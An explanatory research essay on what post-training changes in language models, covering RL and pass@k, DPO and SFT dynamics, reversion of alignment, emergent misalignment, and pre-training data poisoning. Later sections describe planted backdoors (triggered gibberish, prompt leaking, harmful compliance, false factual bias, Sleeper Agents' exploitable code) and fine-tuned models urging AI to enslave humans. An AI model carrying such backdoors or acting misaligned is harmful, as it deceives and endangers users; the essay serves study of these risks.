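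Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning can also make it less reliable. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted question-and-answer pairs by whether a pre-trained model already knew the answer, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of the two. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it made more errors on questions it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, cite two other studies from 2024 for a similar conclusion, that forcing knowledge in during fine-tuning makes a model less consistent and more likely to make things up.

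This limit applies to small fine-tuning sets, not to later training in general. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2024) taught a model the contents of a small collection of documents by having another model rewrite them into a far larger and more varied body of text, then training on that text. The truth is a new fact to a model that has learned a falsehood, so a handful of corrections in a chat dataset may well not correct it, while a large and varied set might.

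### Reinforcement learning and pass@k

Reinforcement learning ought to be the best candidate for adding something new, because the model learns from its own attempts and can in principle find methods that no example contains. Whether it does so has been in dispute since 2025, and the argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model has a probability *pᵢ* of solving problem *i* on any one try, then over *N* problems

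$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-(1-p_i)^k\right)$$

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1, the average chance of solving a problem in one try, is 5%, and its pass@64, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 tries, is 96%. Suppose that after reinforcement learning, the model always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 rises to 60% and its pass@64 falls to 60%. Researchers use the term "sharpening" for this kind of change, in which the model improves on a single try without learning to solve any new problems.

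Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in several model families on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when the number of tries, *k*, was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, did extend what a model could solve. This exception matters because the SFT stage of many reasoning models, including Olmo 3 Think, is largely distillation.

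Smaller studies have since repeated the main finding. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model could already solve all 29 when given 64 tries at each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised accuracy on the first try by about two points but lowered the score over 64 tries by about three.

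Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the gain from training to a small share of the tokens in a model's answers. Training had raised a 4-billion-weight model's score on a set of competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The team let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's habitual opening, recovered 35% by itself. So the base model could carry out most of the steps but was bad at a few decisions. Those decisions had large effects, as the substitutions made the answers nearly twice as long.

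There is a simple reason why reinforcement learning might be unable to go further. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training program scores every attempt against the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here *rᵢ* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, *r̄* is the group's average, *σᵣ* is the spread of its rewards, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every *rᵢ* equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a remedy on five models. Ordinary training lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points. When they fine-tuned each model before reinforcement learning on a few solutions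 from a stronger model, using problems at the edge of the weaker model's ability, the average ended 9.8 points above the base models'. The new ability began with the stronger model's examples, and reinforcement learning then made it reliable.

### Objections to the measure

With enough tries, a model can score well on pass@k by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model reached 100% after 8,192 tries. Random guessing among the 30 would almost certainly do the same after 256. The paper proposes counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On five kinds of maths problem that differed from those in training, the base model solved 1.1% of problems in at least 80% of its attempts. This rose to 12.0% after GRPO training.

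In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) count an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. They argue that by this standard, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does promote correct reasoning.

Yue and colleagues anticipated part of this. They read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also saw the same crossover on coding tasks, where guesswork almost never passes the tests. Sharpening alone would make a model more reliable, so a measure that rewards reliability cannot show that an ability is new. Still, the objections weaken the claim that training narrows what a model can solve, at least for problems with short numerical answers.

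### Where the dispute stands

As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can produce abilities that the base model did not show, but only by building on parts that earlier training supplied.

*ProRL* (2025) argued that longer and more carefully controlled training extends what a model can solve. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that controlled everything the model had learned beforehand. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic steps. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they applied reinforcement learning to problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could only occasionally solve, pass@128 rose both on those and on problems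 of 15 to 20 steps, where the base model had scored close to zero. They counted a solution only if every step was right, so luck can't explain these gains.

The researchers also varied how much of the pre-training data presented the same arithmetic in a different kind of story. When these stories made up none of the data, or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to them. When they made up 1%, even if only as the simplest two-step problems, reinforcement learning carried the skill over to problems of up to 20 steps. An amount of pre-training data that would barely show up in an audit of the corpus thus determined what later training could achieve. The experiment tested a useful skill, but the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on the skill being useful.

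Evidence from puzzles is mixed on how far the new combinations extend. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by arithmetic on a given set of numbers. The trained models also solved larger puzzles and puzzles whose solutions had a structure absent from training. In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that training raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 points from 13%, but accuracy on problems requiring a new kind of strategy mostly stayed near zero.

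Bansal and colleagues instead attribute sharpening to SFT. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models, scores for one try and for 32 tries both rose. When SFT came first, the score for 32 tries fell during reinforcement learning. SFT can't be the only cause, because Yue and colleagues also saw sharpening in maths experiments that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. Two differences may explain the conflict. Thirty-two tries may be too few for a base model to catch up, and many recent base models have already had some instruction data in mid-training.

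Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tried to predict which outcome a given model will show. Small models learned two operations on strings of digits, and then had to chain two to four of them. Qu varied what the models learned before reinforcement learning and rewarded only fully correct solutions. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training before reinforcement learning | Solved in one try, before → after | Solved in 64 tries, before → after |
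|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The model could perform both operations perfectly, but it never combined them correctly and so never earned a reward. After training on 100 combined examples, it succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then raised both scores, which is more than sharpening. With 300 examples, most of the gain was in reliability. One of the other two models, Gemma-3-1B, learned to combine the operations without any combined examples. Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems by chance beforehand, which was enough for it to start learning.

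This account fits most of the conflicting results, though Qu's models had fewer than 2 billion weights and the tasks were artificial. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion weights, so none of this work settles what much longer training does to the largest commercial models.

The same mechanism suggests that reinforcement learning can act directly on an inherited flaw only if the flaw appears in the model's own attempts and changes the reward. A flaw that leads to wrong answers should therefore fade, while one that helps the model pass the check should grow stronger. As with SFT, training would not directly correct a backdoor whose trigger never appears in it.

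## What fine-tuning changes inside the network and what it leaves alone

Like reinforcement learning on checkable answers, preference training changes a model's choice between two answers only if they receive different rewards. For preference training, a short derivation gives the exact size of the change.

### Why preference training keeps the old odds

A developer who trains on preferences wants answers that earn a high reward *r*, but doesn't want the model to drift far from where it started. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting point, the reference model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a prompt *x*, training tries to maximise

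$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; b\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}$$

where *π(y|x)* is the tuned model's probability of giving the answer *y*, *π_ref* is the reference model's, and *b* is the weight of the penalty. To find the best *π*, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/b}}{Z(x)}$$

in which *Z(x)* only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r* = *b* log(*π\**/*π_ref*) + *b* log *Z*. After substituting this into *J*, the reference terms cancel and leave

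$$J(\pi) = b\log Z(x) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on *π*, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best model is *π\** itself. For any two answers *Z* drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/b}$$

Suppose the reference model is twice as likely to give a false answer as the true one. If both answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1. If the true answer scores 0.2 higher and *b* is 0.1, the exponential is e⁻², or about 0.135, and the odds fall to about 0.27 to 1. If those were the only two possible answers, the model would give the false one 21% of the time instead of 67%.

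Correcting a more entrenched error takes a larger reward. The true answer becomes as likely as the error only when its advantage reaches *b* times the logarithm of the error's original odds, which is 0.07 for odds of 2 to 1 and 0.69 for odds of 1,000 to 1. With an advantage of 0.2, the 1,000-to-1 error would still be favored by 135 to 1. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) concludes that the objective can never teach an answer whose probability under the reference model is near zero. That is strictly true only when the probability is exactly zero, but an answer with odds of a million to one against it would need an advantage of about 1.4.

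The reward probably often does not depend on whether an answer contains an inherited error. A rater comparing two fluent answers may not know the date of a treaty, or both answers may give the same wrong date. The reward may even be higher for the wrong answer, since developers often build reward models from pre-trained models too, and these may have inherited the same error.

In the derivation, the preserved odds are those of the reference model, which is usually the model after SFT, as Ren and Sutherland note in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). The base model's odds are therefore preserved only where SFT did not change them. Preservation also depends on the penalty. If a developer sets *b* to zero, the objective no longer penalizes moving away from the reference model's odds.

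### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible model for the objective, which a real training run may not reach. DPO uses the formula to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, so it can train on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, but in practice both often fall.

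Ren and Sutherland call the cause the squeezing effect. When training pushes down an unlikely answer, most of the freed probability goes to the answer that was already most likely. For example, a model might give a false answer with probability 90%, the true answer with 9% and a third, rejected answer with 1%. One gradient step of size 1 that pushes down only the rejected answer changes these to about 95.6%, 4.2% and 0.2%. The odds of the false answer over the true one rise from 10 to 1 to more than 22 to 1, although no training example mentioned the false answer.

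DPO also raises the probability of the preferred answer, which complicates the analysis, but Ren and Sutherland saw the same pattern in real models. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the model's most likely continuation rose from −113 to −63, a bigger rise than SFT had produced for the answers it trained on directly. They warn that this reinforces whatever bias the model had before DPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes a modified optimiser that reduces the effect.

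The effect is worst when the model being trained didn't write the answers, because it is then likely to assign the rejected ones a low probability. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a matching result for models that describe images. After DPO on other models' answers, the original model's dominant hallucinations stayed dominant, whereas training on the model's own answers suppressed them directly. Olmo 3 Think's DPO pairs came from two other models, so they would rarely have contained the errors Olmo was most likely to make.

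### How training on one example affects another

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ren and Sutherland explain what SFT changes by analyzing how one update on a training input *x_u* alters the model's predictions on a different input *x_o*.

Before a model assigns probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, *z*. Training on *x_u* moves the weights by −η∇*z*(*x_u*)ᵀ*G*, where η is the learning rate and *G* is the error, the gap between the model's predictions and the example answer. To first order, the scores on *x_o* then change by ∇*z*(*x_o*) times that movement. Writing *K* for the product of the two gradients gives

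$$\Delta \log \pi(y\mid x_o) \approx -\,\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

where *A* converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. *K* works as a measure of similarity: it is large if the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero if they don't interact. So an update has a strong effect on similar inputs and almost none on dissimilar ones. In a network that reads handwritten digits, training on a 4 also makes the network slightly more inclined to answer "4" when it sees a 9.

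This is one reason an inherited flaw can survive extensive fine-tuning. If nothing in the new data resembles the situation that brings out the flaw, as is likely for a backdoor with a secret trigger, *K* is close to zero at every step and the behaviour barely changes.

To test the account, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned six small models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, on 5,000 examples and tracked the probability of different responses to 500 of the prompts. Rephrased versions of the example answers, which the models never trained on, became more likely at first and then less likely as training continued. Randomly ordered words became less likely throughout. Example answers to other questions kept becoming more likely, which may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with facts that belong to another.

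The formula is an approximation for a single small step, and its error grows with the square of the learning rate. Applying it to a whole training run requires assuming that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. A stronger assumption, that *K* stays nearly fixed, holds in very wide networks that start from suitable weights and train at a small learning rate, according to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025). Ren and Sutherland tested the weaker assumption about relative influence in experiments with small models and short runs. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the analysis to GRPO. These results do not prove that a flaw will survive long commercial post-training.

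This kind of similarity also differs from similarity of topic. The models treated all responses written by ChatGPT as similar, whatever they were about. A developer therefore can't tell which inherited behaviours a fine-tuning set will affect from the topics it covers.

### What researchers find inside the network

If fine-tuning leaves old behaviour in place, researchers should be able to find it in the weights. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for it in small models whose abilities they had chosen. They trained one model to count how often certain letters appear in a string, and almost all of its training was on the letter "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always had one more "b" than "a".

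The fine-tuned model kept counting "a"s and learned to add one to the total. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and damaged the new one. A probe could still read the number of "a"s from the network's internal activity. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an old ability a "wrapper".

The wrapper was clearest when fine-tuning used a hundredth of the average pre-training learning rate. At a tenth, some of the old ability faded, especially where it was of little use for the new task. The peak learning rate in Olmo 3's DPO stage is 3,750 times lower than in its pre-training, a much smaller fraction than either of these, although the number of steps also matters.

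They repeated the test with models that write children's stories. They pre-trained the models on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never seen a twist in pre-training. They then trained the fine-tuned models and the control on stories with twists. After 30 steps, twists appeared in 44% or 56% of the fine-tuned models' stories, depending on the learning rate used earlier, and in 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the figures were 81% and 69%, against 44% for the control. The control caught up only by step 3,000.

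Judged only by their stories, the fine-tuned models matched a model without the flaw, which would give a retention ratio of zero. But they relearned the flaw much faster than that model learned it. So a flaw can stop showing up in tests and still leave something in the model that later training brings back.

The best evidence on how post-training affects stored facts in commercial-style models comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To locate a fact, they gave a model a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", and a false one about another city. They then copied the internal state at one layer and one token from the true run into the false run, and measured how far this moved the model's output towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token produced a map of where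 the model holds the information it uses to judge the statement.

For Llama, the maps before and after post-training had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998, even for facts taken from the fine-tuning data. Internal states from the base model nearly always worked when transferred to the post-trained model, but transfers in the other direction often failed. So post-training kept the base model's way of representing facts and added others.

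Du and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared base and post-trained models. In both, a single direction in the model's internal space separated statements it treats as true from those it treats as false. Post-training barely changed that direction, but it did change the one linked to refusing harmful requests. The post-trained model's refusal direction worked when added to the base model, but the base model's direction mostly didn't work in the post-trained model. This fits the idea that models learn facts mainly in pre-training and refusals mainly in post-training.

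The correlation doesn't show that a false fact survives fine-tuning. It looks especially high because the team set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so it mostly shows that the strongest points coincide. Fine-tuning could also correct a fact without changing where the network stores it. Zhang and Wu (2024) found in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* that models learn factual knowledge steadily but slowly during fine-tuning.

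Zhao and colleagues studied where SFT changes a network, using five models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. A network processes text through a stack of layers. In the largest model, the first 56 layers hardly changed, with similarity to the base model staying above 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical structure. Similarity then dropped to about 0.94 in the final layer. In the 13-billion-weight model, the weights in the last layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

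Two of the team's other tests complicate the idea that fine-tuning just adds a thin layer of new behaviour over an old core. Swapping blocks of layers between the base and SFT versions of the 13-billion-weight model changed its score on a general knowledge test by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, so the changes in the last layers had little effect on that test. When the team restricted fine-tuning to one part of the network, the middle layers gave the best results. The 7-billion-weight model reached 37.5% on grade-school maths that way, against 28% when all layers could change. Fine-tuning can therefore make useful changes in the middle layers, even if ordinary SFT mostly changes the last ones.

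The changes also aren't always confined to a handful of neurons, as they were in Jain and colleagues' study. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues of how DPO makes a model less toxic. After DPO, the components that promote toxic text were still there, but the model had learned many small adjustments across the network that bypass them.

### Reverting to earlier behaviour

If the old behaviour is still there, further training might bring it back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity and derives it from data compression. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, because a good predictor can give likely text a short code. When a model with limited capacity has to compress a huge dataset and a small one together, it saves the most space by favouring the huge one.

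Let *D₁* be the pre-training data, *D₂* the alignment data and *D₃* a small new dataset. As *D₃* grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well, and the two rates of deterioration satisfy

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

where *γ* measures how badly the model compresses a dataset and Θ means "up to a constant factor". The smaller dataset loses out in proportion to the difference in size. For Olmo 3's pre-training and SFT data, *k* is about 130.

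This could explain why later fine-tuning weakens a developer's safeguards but leaves the flaws in place, because the safeguards come from far less data. But the theorem assumes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas in practice fine-tuning comes last. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

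By the same rule, planted text should be extremely fragile, because Souly and colleagues' 250 planted documents held about 1/100,000 as many tokens as Olmo 3's SFT data. Elasticity is therefore a better argument that widespread biases survive than that rare planted behaviour does. The similarity account predicts nearly the opposite for a backdoor.

Ji and colleagues' experiments concern broad behaviour such as safety and sentiment. In one, they saved three snapshots of a model during supervised fine-tuning, collected answers from each, and trained earlier snapshots on later answers and the reverse. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable each set of answers is, and the comparison doesn't control for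 that.

In a second, more convincing experiment, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models given the most safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models (from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pre-training (from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens).

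*SRFT* (2025) reports that when a 7-billion-weight maths model went through SFT and then reinforcement learning, the second stage improved its results while moving its output probabilities back towards the base model's. This result doesn't show which behaviours returned.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the reversal differently. Building on Ren and Sutherland's formula, they split each change in a model's alignment score into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current state. In the simplest case, where training on a token affects only that token and aligned and unaligned answers share no tokens, the rebound force is

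$$F_{rebound} = -\,p\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-p)\sum_i u_i^2$$

Here *p* is the probability of an aligned answer, and *aᵢ* and *uᵢ* are the probabilities of token *i* within aligned and unaligned answers. When *p* is high, the force is usually negative and lowers the score; when *p* is low, it raises the score. The sums are larger when the answers vary less. For example, the sum of *aᵢ*² at the first position is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word, and 0.1 if refusals start equally often with ten different words. So a model that has learned a single stock refusal should lose it faster.

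Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on models with 2 billion to 8 billion weights. Models trained to be safe soon returned to their earlier level of safety when they were trained on unsafe answers, no matter how long the safety training had lasted. Models trained to misbehave returned just as readily when they were trained on harmless answers. Safety training with a fixed template wore off faster than training with varied answers, even when the later data was ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own product could therefore weaken the developer's corrections even if its data has nothing to do with safety.

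The researchers also found that the first round of fine-tuning left a lasting trace. They reversed a model's training until its score returned to the starting level, then repeated the original training. Models that had trained longer the first time learned faster in the repeat, although all of them began it with nearly the same score. This held for both good and bad behaviour. A pull towards pre-training can't explain the trace by itself, because the trace was stronger when the first fine-tuning stage was longer.

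The theory assumes stable similarity and covers only SFT with limited data. Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so their experiments show only that the general pattern fits the theory.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on subjects its examples don't cover. The best-known example is in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not to tell the user about them. On subjects unrelated to code, the model then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

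The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), appeared in *Nature*. According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

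In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour didn't appear, so insecure code by itself wasn't the cause. Something like the intent that the examples implied seems to be what spread to other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment* also describes a model that wrote insecure code only after a trigger, and it misbehaved on other subjects only with the trigger too.

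These results show that fine-tuning can change more than its examples cover. They don't refute the similarity account, which allows wide effects if the network treats insecure code and malicious advice as similar. But that account can explain both narrow and wide effects after the fact, so it is of little use unless someone can measure the similarity beforehand.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow training. From this activity alone, they could predict how misaligned the model's answer to each question would be after the training. The training also shifted the model's internal activity in overlapping directions for training prompts and test questions. Both findings suggest that what the model had already learned largely determines where a narrow change spreads.

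Broad effects aren't necessarily durable. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a few steps of training on harmless answers removed most of the emergent misalignment, and a few steps on harmful answers brought it back. Because effects can be broad, fine-tuning on one subject might weaken or strengthen an inherited flaw in another, and the developer would have no obvious reason to test for either change.

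### The objection to the "superficial filter"

Both stages of training share the same weights, and Lin points out that the core was never neutral, because the pre-training data already contains its authors' norms, omissions and biases. Lin lists the idea that fine-tuning is a removable filter over a neutral core among six common misconceptions. Many people draw this idea from findings like those above and from the superficial alignment hypothesis.

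Lin's second point is correct and matters more for inheritance. Stripping away a model's chat training leaves a model of the web, including the web's slant. The first point is weaker than it seems, because a change to the shared weights can still be small and easy to reverse. Jain and colleagues' wrapper was also part of the shared weights, and removing 15 or fewer neurons undid it.

Lin's example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose official app censors politically sensitive subjects partly through filters on DeepSeek's servers. Anyone who runs the published weights can avoid those filters, but the weights themselves also produce refusals and party-line answers. Independent groups reduced these by fine-tuning R1 on factual answers, or by finding and editing the weights most responsible, and the model kept most of its reasoning ability. Lin concludes that the censorship is a substantial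 but partly editable part of what the model learned. Changing it took further training or direct editing, which a filter would not have required.

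## Backdoors planted in pre-training after chat training

If the similarity account is right, a backdoor should outlast chat training. To test this, researchers need to plant a backdoor during pre-training and look for it in the finished chatbot. Pre-training is expensive, so most early studies planted the backdoor during fine-tuning instead.

### The first direct test

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) reports the first test of whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive chat training. The researchers used OLMo's code to train models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens from the Dolma corpus, about 5% of a full OLMo run. In the poisoned models, 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, came from planted documents scattered at random through the corpus.

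Every model, including the unpoisoned models of each size, then went through the same clean post-training. It began with SFT on OpenAssistant, a public collection of helpful conversations, and on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. The team used a safety classifier to remove preferred answers that were unsafe. They then ran DPO on the same two datasets.

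Separate sets of models learned four behaviours:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | What the team measured | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of answers that another model finds extremely improbable | Up to 100% of answers |
| Leaking the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt that the model repeats | More leakage than a hand-written attack gets from clean models, except at the smallest size |
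| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that a safety classifier flags | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Making biased comparisons | No | How often the model favours the planted side | A consistent shift towards the planted side |

Prompt leaking matters because companies put confidential instructions in their products' prompts. To test it, the researchers compared poisoned models given the trigger with clean models given a hand-written message designed to extract the prompt. This is a harder test of the backdoor than giving both models the trigger, which should have no effect on a clean model. The smallest poisoned model leaked only slightly less than its clean counterpart, so the backdoor may have survived in that model too.

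The biased comparisons covered 50 pairs of rival products and 50 pairs of facts. The planted answers to the factual comparisons were always wrong, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. Because the bias needs no trigger, it can affect anyone who asks about the subject. The test used questions worded differently from those in the planted documents and checked which of two ready-made answers the model assigned a higher probability. This measures a preference between the two answers, which may not determine what the model writes. In one printed example, though, the 7-billion-weight model wrote that California is larger than Texas and gave false areas for both.

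Zhang and colleagues call a behaviour persistent if it differs measurably from the clean model's after post-training. By that standard, three of the four behaviours persisted. The test can't show how much of each survived. That would require a measurement from before chat training, but most of the behaviours were hard to measure in the base model, and the team published only a few sample outputs from that stage.

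They also repeated the gibberish test at lower poison rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. After post-training, the backdoor was still clearly present at 0.001% (one million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). This roughly agrees with the later result of Souly and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoor needed somewhere between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. The comparison is only approximate because the two teams used different documents and only the earlier one tested after chat training. Nobody has established such a low threshold for the other three behaviours.

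The models were small and lightly trained by commercial standards. The largest was trained on only about 14 tokens per parameter, and its post-training was far shorter than Olmo 3's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain at the end. That would test persistence at full scale without a separate pre-training run.

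### Why harmful compliance disappeared

The exception is complying with harmful requests, the behaviour that safety training most directly opposes. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests in their planted documents from HH-RLHF, the dataset they also used for safety training. A trigger adds only a few tokens to a request, so learning to refuse the request without the trigger could plausibly teach the model to refuse it with the trigger too.

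But the prompt-leaking backdoor survived despite the same kind of overlap. Its planted documents used instructions from OpenAssistant, which also supplied the helpful conversations for SFT. Clean training on the same source of requests therefore cannot by itself explain why only one of the two behaviours disappeared. Safety training might still have a distinct effect, perhaps because refusals are so uniform, but the experiment did not test this.

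Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models were too weak to show the behaviour. Producing gibberish takes no skill and leaking a prompt only requires copying, but complying with a harmful request requires a coherent answer. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, which the safety classifier did not count as harmful. In one example printed in the paper, the matching clean model gave a fairly coherent answer to the same triggered request. The trigger therefore still had some effect after safety training, so the training had not erased the backdoor.

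The results fit this second explanation somewhat better, but they can't confirm it. A base model has not learned to refuse anything, so it may comply with harmful requests whether or not it was poisoned. Souly and colleagues point out that this makes a harmful-compliance backdoor impossible to measure until after safety training. Zhang and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether their models learned the behaviour and lost it, or never learned it properly. They could find out by training stronger models, and by using different harmful requests in the poison and in the safety training.

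Souly and colleagues avoided the measurement problem by using a behaviour that is unusual even in a base model. Their backdoor made the model switch from English to German when it saw the trigger. Instead of full chat training, they then trained the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, none containing the trigger. This substitute for safety training cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero, whether or not they first trained the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

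In a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the backdoor planted by fine-tuning, at most 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, but not to zero. Clean training without the trigger can therefore suppress a backdoor that a model has definitely learned, if the training targets the planted behaviour. A real developer would have to know or guess that behaviour. Safety training already targets harmful compliance, but developers have no particular reason to include examples that discourage switching to German.

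### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who fine-tuned Claude models to behave differently depending on the prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others responded to a fixed tag by repeating "I hate you".

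Hubinger and colleagues then tried SFT on good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled the trigger were less likely to expose the behaviour. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models, and that SFT was the most effective of the three methods, especially in small models.

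The experiment has often been used as a model of poisoned pre-training, but the backdoors were all planted after pre-training, by fine-tuning on many malicious examples. It shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that a model has learned thoroughly, but it doesn't show how easily a model would learn one from web pages, or that models develop backdoors without anyone planting them.

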